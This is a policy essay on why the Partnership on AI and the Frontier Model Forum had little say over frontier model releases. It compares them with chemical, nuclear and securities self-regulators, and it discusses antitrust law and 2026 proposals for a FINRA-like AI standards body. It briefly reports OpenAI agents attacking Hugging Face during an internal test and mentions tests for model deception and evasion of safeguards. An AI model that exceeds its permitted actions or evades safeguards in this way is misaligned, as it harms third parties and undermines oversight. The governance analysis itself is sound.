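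The European Commission had independent experts write its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. If developers of the most capable models sign the full code, they agree to assess severe risks before release, send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, and notify it of serious incidents. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but the code explains duties in the EU's AI Act that are binding. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them.

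Some American states wrote their own laws. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state. A company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its framework, but it may revise the framework if it publishes its reasons. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The Future of Life Institute counts Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws that set a baseline for developers. Neither the California law nor the New York law requires a state official to approve a launch.

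President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 dealt more directly with releases. It told several agencies to set up voluntary testing of new models before launch, after administration officials disagreed over how strict and how voluntary the programme should be. It also created a clearinghouse through which agencies handle software flaws. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* called the reviews "nominally voluntary", which is fair given what happened to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Officials also told the Commerce Department's testing unit to stop publishing its model reviews while they carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. That made it harder for outsiders to judge whether a restriction was justified.

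### Did companies keep their promises?

In 2025 Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments, using what each had disclosed about its conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero. Companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences private, so the low scores don't prove that their security was poor. But the public had no way to tell which companies had kept their promise to protect model weights.

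By 2025, METR had found and compared twelve company safety frameworks. Most described dangerous capabilities to test for, safeguards, and conditions under which the company would stop deploying or developing a model. So a common form had spread well beyond the companies that started it. But METR had helped invent that form, and comparing the texts cannot show whether the companies followed them.

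The Future of Life Institute tried to judge conduct as well. For its summer 2026 index, it collected public evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and survey answers from five of them. It sorted this material under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Forum member |
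|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes, through Google |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | D- | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

The index has weaknesses. The institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and one indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement against developing superintelligence. The experts set their own weights within each area, and nobody could check the companies' claims independently. Some findings are simple facts, though. Z.ai and Mistral signed the Seoul commitments, but neither had published a safety framework more than a year after the deadline.

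The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came too close to a dangerous limit, and this worried them most. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it replaced its commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors were doing. Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing frontier development, but only if companies in several countries, including China, stop together under terms that everyone can verify.

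The index also found gaps in companies' oversight of release decisions. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal safety advisers, and it was unclear whether any group inside Google DeepMind could halt a release against its executives' wishes. Almost no company had its safety tests independently reviewed. OpenAI disclosed that many of its employees were already using a model before outside testing of it had finished. OpenAI's pause on Astra two months later went further than these findings would have suggested, so a company with weak written commitments may still act carefully.

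### Traces of the industry bodies

Even if none of these bodies decided a release, they might have shaped the rules that companies and governments later used. The index offers some support for this, as the four Forum members rank in the top four, with an average score of 2.07, compared with 0.64 for the other five companies. Every Forum member has also published a safety framework, as the Frontier Model Forum noted in its 2026 report on cyber risks.

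Much of this difference probably existed before the companies joined. The Forum admits only companies that publish guidelines for managing the risks of frontier models, and its founders included the first two to publish full frameworks. The Chinese companies work under different laws, and xAI published a framework without being a member. Meta is a more useful case, because it joined in 2024 and published its framework afterwards. But Meta also signed the Seoul commitments that year, and their deadline for publishing a framework explains its timing at least as well as Forum membership does.

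The texts mostly indicate that governments and individual companies set the main terms and that the Frontier Model Forum explained how to carry them out. The White House commitments led companies to found the Forum. The Seoul commitments repeat much of the White House list, and the Forum describes its members' frameworks as "in line with" Seoul. The Forum published its first technical report in April 2025, after the Seoul deadline had passed.

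There is a stronger case that the Partnership influenced labelling. It published its framework for synthetic media in February 2023, with OpenAI among the first supporters. Five months later, OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House that they would develop ways to mark AI-made content. The timing is consistent with the Partnership's influence, but the companies did not credit it in their commitments, and several were already working on such marks. The Partnership also contributed to the EU's code. Both the code and the Partnership's guidance include outside evaluation and testing before release, but the White House had obtained similar promises three months before the guidance appeared.

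The bodies therefore influenced the rules, but mostly their details. They gave companies shared terms and methods, some of which came into use, and the Partnership may have helped make it normal to promise labelling. There is no comparable sign that they originated the idea of a threshold, the promise to halt or the government's power to intervene.

California's SB 53 could give the Forum more influence. The law requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks, and the Forum is well placed to define those practices. The Forum's 2025 brief on biology already describes an emerging consensus on when a model needs stronger safeguards. If a company wrote that threshold into its framework and then ignored it, California could seek a fine. But the same clause would let the regulated companies shape the standard, and a weak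 consensus would be easy to meet.

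## Why did these bodies have little say over frontier decisions?

There is no public evidence that the Partnership on AI or the Frontier Model Forum ever changed a leading developer's decision about releasing a model. The Partnership is a large and varied body that publishes most of its work, while the Forum is a small group of companies that keeps its most useful exchanges secret. A good explanation should therefore apply to both despite their differences, and also fit other industries in which rivals have tried to police themselves.

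### No penalty for breaking a promise

A company that ignores the Partnership's or the Forum's advice loses almost nothing. The American chemical industry tried the same kind of self-regulation on a much larger scale, and researchers measured the results.

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade association, launched Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

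Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress each year. One code called for continuing cuts in waste without giving an amount, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Its policy was to expel members that persistently broke the codes, but it expelled nobody in the programme's first decade.

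King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. It used the reports on toxic releases that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 factories owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the companies were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Most of these were large, and together they owned roughly a third of the factories.

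Raw emissions would have been misleading, because big factories pollute more than small ones and some products are dirtier to make. King and Lenox therefore built a fairer measure in three steps:

1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl (rubbing) alcohol.
2. For each line of business and each year, they estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally emit.
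3. They scored each factory on the difference between its actual and its expected emissions, and averaged these scores for each company.

Members improved more slowly than non-members on this measure. The gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that removed fixed differences between companies, so King and Lenox were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm, but they found no sign that it helped. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in these years, so the association could have claimed success. Only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme probably contributed little to the cut.

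Companies that polluted more than expected were also more likely to be members. Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose, for example, that membership costs 1 in fees, and following the code costs a clean company another 1 and a dirty company another 6. The boost to its reputation from membership is worth 3 to a clean company and 5 to a dirty one, because the dirty company has more to hide. If nobody checks, the dirty company joins, ignores the code and gains 4. If inspectors enforce the code, the dirty company would lose 2 by joining, so it stays out, while the clean company still gains 1.

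*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three problems with self-regulation programmes: adverse selection; moral hazard, when members don't do what they promised; and free riding, when companies benefit from improvements that others pay for.

Moral hazard fits the AI record well. OpenAI left the computing power used for GPT-4 out of its report, and Meta released Llama 3.1 without a period of restricted access. Neither is known to have faced any consequence at the Partnership. Adverse selection fits less well, because the Forum's members scored highest in the Future of Life Institute's index, while the companies with the weakest safety records stayed out. Those companies may have been deterred by the Forum's entry conditions, or may have seen little value in joining because the AI industry had not had a disaster like Bhopal.

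Some observers think Responsible Care worked better than this. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, cited an analysis that credited peer pressure from executives of leading companies, who urged laggards at industry meetings to follow the codes. Informal pressure has sometimes worked in AI too. In 2019 NVIDIA withheld a large language model, apparently for fear of bad publicity. But there is no record of a forum using informal pressure to stop a product that a company was about to sell.

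The government's treatment of Fable 5 in June 2026 is better evidence that penalties matter, because Anthropic withdrew the model only after persuasion had failed and the Commerce Department had imposed export controls.

### What the nuclear operators had

Andrew King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that successful programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often have outsiders check whether members comply. The standard example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear operators set up in December 1979, nine months after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

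*Hostages of Each Other*, by Rees, gave the first detailed account of how nuclear safety changed after the accident. The title refers to the plant operators, because one badly run plant could ruin the reputation of them all. The Price-Anderson Act, which governs liability for nuclear accidents, tied the operators more closely together. Jack Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, argued that it had in effect made them one another's insurers.

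INPO's inspections, as the oil spill commission described them in 2011, are much more demanding than anything the AI bodies do. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other operators for that inspection alone. Each inspection took five to six weeks, including two at the plant, and the team watched plant staff handle exercises in a simulator.

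INPO then gave the site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 operators and showed them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it at the meeting. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s.

The industry's mutual insurer could also look at the grades, and it charged lower premiums for the best plants. An operator that left INPO would have had to arrange equivalent oversight and would have risked losing its cover. This solved the problem in the two-lab example, where a member could escape any penalty by resigning. A nuclear operator was also free to resign, but it would have struggled to run its plants afterwards.

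Even so, INPO sometimes needed the government. From December 1984, it reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including employees asleep at work. It inspected again and sent letters, but the owner's response did not satisfy it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, then ordered the plant to shut. A panel that INPO had convened condemned the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO's authority also took time to build. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

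| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | Each company assesses itself | Inspectors from INPO and other operators | Some companies write case studies about themselves | Each company tests its own models |
| Who learns of poor results | The trade association | All the chief executives, the insurer and, in serious cases, the regulator | Readers of the case studies | Other members, if the company tells them |
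| What a company risks by leaving | Some reputation | Its insurance | Some reputation | Warnings from rivals |

The evidence that INPO succeeded is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed. Emergency reactor shutdowns became much rarer over three decades, but every operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members for comparison. Federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island. And INPO could miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

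A more important difference between nuclear power and AI is that government regulation limited economic competition between nuclear operators, as King and Lenox noted. An operator that shut a reactor for repairs lost money, but it did not lose its market to a rival. INPO therefore never had to persuade a company to let a competitor get ahead, which is the hardest thing anyone would ask of an AI forum.

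AI companies can even gain from one another's trouble. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, some of its users said they would switch to Anthropic. But events in 2026 brought the companies' interests somewhat closer together. The government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and less than two weeks later the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. After the June shutdown, Anthropic began to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks with several competitors, and by September OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working together on safety. This timing supports the idea that rivals cooperate more closely once they share a threat.

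### Too many members, or too costly a task?

A third explanation is that broad membership keeps a body from agreeing on anything that would burden its members. The Partnership took no position on whether anyone should use facial recognition. When Access Now resigned, it complained that deep disagreements among members had made the resulting documents less useful.

The widest evidence on multistakeholder bodies comes from *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020) by MSI Integrity, a non-profit that grew out of a project at Harvard Law School. The group studied 40 international initiatives that set standards affecting human rights, in fields such as palm oil, clothing and mining. Over ten years it interviewed hundreds of people and analysed more than 1,500 pages of the initiatives' rules. It concluded that the initiatives had failed to hold companies accountable or protect people from abuse, but were useful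 for learning, building trust and trying out ideas.

Broad membership was part of the problem, because civil society groups had different aims and had to agree on a common position before they could bargain with companies. But MSI Integrity considered the companies' power a bigger problem. Reformers usually needed corporate members' votes or consent to strengthen a rule, and companies could outlast them in long negotiations. Most of the initiatives did not require surprise inspections. Of the 18 that could discipline members, only 11 published a list of those they had suspended or expelled.

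The study has limits. MSI Integrity judged the initiatives by their effects on human rights, which is a stricter test than whether companies learned something. It also had no comparison group, unlike King and Lenox's study. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their effects on the people they were meant to protect. MSI Integrity had no evidence of success for many of the others, but that does not show that they failed.

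The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) shows what a narrower group can do. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017 and ran a shared database of hashes, short codes computed from terrorist images and videos. When one company removed a video, it could add the hash so the others could find copies on their own sites without sharing the video itself. Each company still decided what to do about a match. At first they limited the database largely to content from groups on a United Nations sanctions list, so they didn't have to agree among themselves on who counts as a terrorist.

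GIFCT had few members at the start, but its task was also easy. None of the companies wanted terrorist videos on its site, removing them cost little revenue, and European governments were threatening to legislate. The Frontier Model Forum's channel for sharing jailbreaks succeeded under similar conditions.

The Forum is also the best evidence that broad membership is not to blame. It has only six members, all companies with similar technology, and no critics to satisfy, yet it still has not produced a joint rule on when to delay a release. A smaller membership makes it easier to keep secrets and write documents, but it does not reduce what a company loses by delaying.

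### Advice without access to the model

Neither body has a right to examine a member's model before release, which helps explain why so much of their advice is general. The Partnership's staff could suggest questions for Salesforce to ask about CTRL, and the Partnership could recommend outside testing in its 2023 guidance. But without seeing a model's test results, neither body can tell the developer that the model needs another month of work.

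INPO's inspectors had access and expertise. They studied a plant's data for two weeks before they arrived, and INPO matched industry salaries to hire people who understood what they saw. INPO spent $99 million in 2010, about twelve times what the Partnership spent in 2024, and had about 400 employees.

INPO's method would be hard to copy in AI because models change quickly. A reactor runs for decades, so a visit every two years can be enough. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to release its successor in October. An inspection of five or six weeks would have taken up most of the time between the two releases.

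Companies have sometimes tested each other's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic carried out a joint evaluation, but only of models they had already released, as Felstead (2026) noted in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*. The results could improve later models, but they came too late to affect the decision to release the tested models.

Early access doesn't guarantee influence, though. OpenAI let outside experts test GPT-4 early and asked forecasters about the effects of a delay, but neither group could make it delay the release. These bodies also lack access partly because they are weak, since companies decide whom to let in. A forum that could penalize a company could demand to see its model.

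### What competition law forbids

A more sympathetic reason AI companies have given for not restraining one another is that doing so might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead explained that courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm.

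Under these rules, companies can probably share warnings or test methods if they are careful, but an agreement to pause is much riskier. If three companies agree to hold back their next models for six months, their customers have to keep using older products. A court could see the pause as an agreement to restrict output, a classic antitrust offence.

A safety motive might not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that stopped its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was harmful. AI companies might therefore have to show not only that a pause would prevent a disaster but also that it would help competition, for instance by making customers trust new products more.

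European law is similar. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. It allows an exception if an agreement promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts companies no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield (2021) examined fourteen ways AI developers might cooperate, some of them meant for much more advanced AI, and concluded that several could break Article 101.

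In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. An agreement between AI companies to pause development would have the opposite purpose, which would help their defence, but they would still have to prove that a less restrictive measure would not have worked.

The legal position in the United States became less clear in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their guidelines on when competitors may collaborate. Two existing laws offer partial protection from antitrust liability. One clarifies that courts should judge joint research under the rule of reason and limits damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. The other, from 2015, exempts companies that exchange information about cyber threats.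 Felstead proposed extending both to AI safety, with any protection for pauses limited in time and tied to specific dangers.

### Was the law an obstacle or an excuse?

In September 2026 this legal question became a public dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in an essay and wrote that certain safety conversations between companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. On 18 September, less than a week after the essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

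The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the possible victims as paying subscribers. The complaint contains no internal documents and relies almost entirely on executives' public statements. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies understood the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. The companies may well win, but the case gives lawyers at every AI company a reason to tell executives not to discuss a pause in public or with one another.

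The companies found some support in Congress. In July Senators Banks and Schiff had introduced a bill to exempt AI companies from antitrust law when they share information about threats, according to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026). Senators also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). A law limited to threat information would protect exchanges like the Forum's but would not obviously cover an agreement to delay a model.

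Officials and critics suspected the companies' motives. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that the companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse.

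Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Two thought business review letters, in which the Justice Department states how it views a company's specific plan, might help. Requesting a letter would be slower than making an announcement, but it would let companies learn whether a particular pause was acceptable before they agreed to it.

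Antitrust law is therefore a real obstacle to an agreed pause, but it doesn't explain most of what happened between 2016 and 2026. It restricts agreements between companies, and each company is still free to be cautious on its own. OpenAI did not need a waiver to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Antitrust law did not require Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to weaken their individual pledges to pause. It also does not generally stop a company from showing an unreleased model to independent experts at the Partnership.

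Companies that wanted to cooperate usually found a legal way to do it. All the Forum's members signed its information-sharing agreement without a new antitrust exemption. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argued that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead thought that carrying out this promise could break the law, but OpenAI published it despite that risk.

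The law can be a real obstacle and not just an excuse, because fear of a lawsuit can prevent cooperation that a court would have allowed. Such cases may stay hidden, since companies rarely announce the proposals their lawyers reject. Still, there is no public case before 2026 in which the law stopped companies that were ready to delay a model together.

### Governments become the conveners

Starting in 2023, governments took over much of the work of bringing AI companies together, and companies that wanted to appear responsible had new places to do so.

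This explains why the bodies did not gain influence after 2023, but not why they had so little before. The Partnership had almost seven years in which no government ran a comparable process for frontier models. During that time, OpenAI did not let the Partnership make any of the main decisions about GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-4.

Other industries also give little reason to think that an active government weakens self-regulation. INPO grew stronger with a federal regulator behind it, and the two met four times a year. In finance, the oil spill commission found the opposite danger, that government can leave too much to industry. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Bear Stearns and others badly underestimated their exposure to falling house prices, and the commission ended the programme in 2008, when its chairman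 called it "fundamentally flawed".

Neither the Partnership nor the Forum had a regulator that would act on its findings, the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission acted at Peach Bottom. Governments built their own processes and mostly left the two bodies to advise.

### Influence that is hard to see

Defenders of the bodies can object that all these explanations wrongly assume the bodies had little say. If the bodies exert influence through people, vocabulary and templates, they may affect a decision years later without any document mentioning the Partnership or the Forum. This is what we would expect if Dafoe is right that most of the value of governance work lies in such assets.

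Some people have moved between the bodies and the companies. Steven Adler, who helped write the Partnership's account of its 2019 dinner on risky research, later worked on safety at OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who led the Partnership's white paper on publication, later worked on policy at OpenAI. They probably retained some of what they learned at the Partnership.

However, companies can also influence these bodies in this way. If OpenAI later used a phrase from the Partnership's 2023 guidance, its own employee in the working group may have supplied it.

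Researchers could find better evidence in several ways:

- **Drafts.** A company's release checklist might copy unusual wording, or even an error, from a body's guidance. An earlier draft without the wording would show which came first.
- **Separate interviews.** Several people might independently describe the same meeting, the plan that the company had before it and what changed afterwards. Shevlane's interviews about GPT-2 uncovered this kind of detail, including the phone calls to Connor Leahy.
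- **Comparison with outsiders.** King and Lenox compared members with similar companies that had not joined. In AI, researchers could check whether Amazon and Meta changed their testing after they joined the Forum, and whether companies outside it made the same changes at the same time.
- **Court records.** If the antitrust suit goes ahead, the plaintiffs may obtain internal messages about what the companies discussed. Evidence that they hope will prove a conspiracy could also show whether a forum helped to bring about a delay.

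The comparison would be weak because the Forum has only six members, and most of them were responding to the same government deadlines. One well-documented case would be more convincing than a statistical test.

The objection is persuasive about everyday practice, such as how companies label AI-made images or describe a model's risks, but less persuasive about decisions to release models. A former Partnership employee who helps design a test may make a model safer, but that does not show that the Partnership affected whether the company released it. Until someone names a release decision that the Partnership affected, the possibility of hidden influence is a reason to be less certain, but not evidence of that influence.

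### How well each explanation fits

The Partnership before 2023 and the Forum since then make a useful test, because the two bodies differ in size, membership and purpose.

| Rank | Explanation | Fits the Partnership before 2023? | Fits the Forum? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No penalties | Yes | Yes | Leaves open why members never created any |
| 2 | No shared fate, and no regulator behind the body | Yes | Yes, though less so since mid-2026 | INPO's members hardly competed with one another |
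| 3 | No access to unreleased models | Yes | Partly, since members may share early warnings | Outsiders who had access often changed nothing |
| 4 | Competition law | Hardly | Yes, for an agreed pause | Each company could still delay alone |
| 5 | Governments took over as conveners | No | Partly | The bodies were already weak |
| 6 | Membership too broad | Partly | No | Six similar companies did no better |

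I rank the lack of penalties first because it applied to both bodies throughout, and because companies behaved differently when someone could penalize them. I rank the lack of a shared fate just below it, though it may be the deeper cause. Nuclear operators accepted inspections and grades because each feared that an accident at another plant would hurt its own business. AI companies had no comparable fear for most of this period, so they had little reason to give a forum the power to punish them.

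The order of the lower-ranked reasons is less certain. Competition law could move up if the courts or company records reveal that lawyers blocked a serious plan for a joint delay. It would also matter more if the companies became willing to pause together, because it would then be an obstacle to something they wanted to do.

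## Would the proposed self-regulator for frontier AI be different?

The Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum had no penalties, no right to inspect unreleased models and no backing from a regulator. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that could eventually have all three. By September Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a similar body. Both plans were modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers in the United States, but the companies' plan did not include an equivalent of the government agency that gives FINRA its power.

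### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private corporation funded by brokerage firms and overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its main predecessor began policing brokers in 1939. In 2025 FINRA had 4,382 employees and a budget of $1.5 billion, nearly 180 times what the Partnership on AI spent in 2024.

Federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong to FINRA, so a broker that resigns gives up most of its business. FINRA drafts the rules for its members, but the SEC must invite public comment on most rules and approve them before they take effect. FINRA's examiners inspect firms, visiting the riskier ones more often, and can demand documents and testimony. If they find a breach, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

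FINRA's board must have more public governors than industry governors, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy noted in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. They added that this protection can weaken over time because public governors can develop their own conflicts of interest.

The SEC has gradually taken more control of FINRA's work. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, described the SEC as moving "from holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room". The SEC increasingly determines FINRA's rules and reviews its decisions, though FINRA still does much of the daily work.

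FINRA can miss a disaster even with these powers. Bernard Madoff's brokerage belonged to FINRA and its predecessor for decades while Madoff ran one of the largest frauds in history. FINRA said it had no authority over the investment-advice business where the fraud took place. The SEC, which did have that authority, also missed the fraud.

### The Hassabis plan

Hassabis published his plan on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He argued that competition was pushing frontier AI ahead of anyone's understanding of it, and that the United States should set up a Standards Body under federal oversight. The body would choose benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, and update them regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier, regardless of what country it came from or whether its weights were open. Models below the thresholds,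 such as those of most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

This definition is easier to apply than the Partnership's, which let a company call its best model merely "advanced" and avoid the strictest advice.

At first, developers would voluntarily give the body their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Hassabis wanted this second stage to follow quickly but did not say who would decide that the tests were ready.

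Suppose a developer submits a model on 1 March and plans to launch it on 31 March. The body and the US National Laboratories test whether the model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Other tests check for deception and attempts to get around safeguards. On 20 March the testers find that the model can help a beginner attack a power grid. In the voluntary stage, the developer could still launch on schedule, but in the compulsory stage it would have to fix the problem first or give up the American market.

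Even the voluntary stage would improve on the Forum, because someone outside the company would know about the problem before launch. Britain's AI Security Institute published its worrying results on GPT-6 Astra only after OpenAI had released the model.

Developers would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train models to pass them. It would also encourage developers to vet important staff, protect their computers and spend enough on safety research. Hassabis suggested that it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the danger became serious enough. The published mandates of the Partnership and the Forum do not include coordinating a slowdown.

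A review before release would leave a gap similar to the one in FINRA's authority over Madoff. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal OpenAI test, so a rule about releases would not have covered them. Nguyen and colleagues therefore wanted any agreement to include access to unreleased systems that companies use internally.

### The Treasury's version stalls

Hassabis told Axios he hoped the body would be running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Senator Dave McCormick also supported a FINRA for frontier AI, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

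The Trump administration was already considering something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. The plan was meant to satisfy both banks, which wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, and AI companies, which wanted something more predictable than the orders that had delayed their models in June. Both groups would have had a larger role in setting standards.

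It was unclear how the new regulator would be funded, what tests it would require and what the SEC would do. The SEC's usual expertise is in companies that sell securities to the public, and OpenAI and Anthropic were still private. An agency with few AI specialists would have struggled to tell whether a safety test was any good.

The Trump administration drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for the most advanced AI developers. Officials circulated the draft internally, but it then stalled, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The White House had meanwhile been writing a separate, voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House planned to show the details only to companies that might take part.

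### Three companies plan their own authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development on 12 September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that the companies were working together on an idea from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

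On 28 September Stan reported that the planned body would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had first wanted federal oversight but were now planning their own body without it. The stalled order may explain the change, since the companies could set up a private organisation without waiting for the White House or Congress.

The authority's expected tasks included writing rules for reporting incidents. That would fill a gap left by the Forum, which does not receive formal incident reports. The companies had not decided how they would enforce the authority's rules, who would belong to it, or whether it would test models itself.

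| | FINRA | Hassabis plan | Standards Authority, as of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | Most firms that trade securities for the public | Nobody at first; later, developers that want to deploy frontier models in the US | Undecided |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC, in most cases | The body sets the tests, under federal oversight | The companies' own body, with no government approval |
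| Access to models | Does not apply, but examiners can demand members' records | Up to 30 days before release | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None at first; later, no US deployment for a model that fails | Undecided |
| Funding | The industry | Mostly the industry | No public details |
| Public seats | A majority over industry seats | Independent experts and open-source representatives, with no stated majority | No public details |

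All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum. They have not publicly said whether the authority would replace the Forum, become part of it or work alongside it. Keeping the two separate would let members keep sharing warnings without fear of punishment, but if the authority never saw those warnings, it would know less than the companies it regulated.

### What a company would lose by leaving

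The two-lab example from the beginning shows why compulsory membership matters. Once a firm outside the body has released its model, a member's payoff is 3 if it waits and 5 if it resigns and releases its own. Suppose the law keeps unreviewed models out of the American market, and losing this market lowers a lab's payoff by 4. The member would then get only 1 by resigning and releasing, so it does better to stay and wait.

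An outside firm that wants American customers would face the same loss, so it would be less likely to release first, but a Chinese developer with no American business would lose nothing. If that developer published open weights abroad, people in the United States could probably still download them, even if American companies could not legally sell access to the model.

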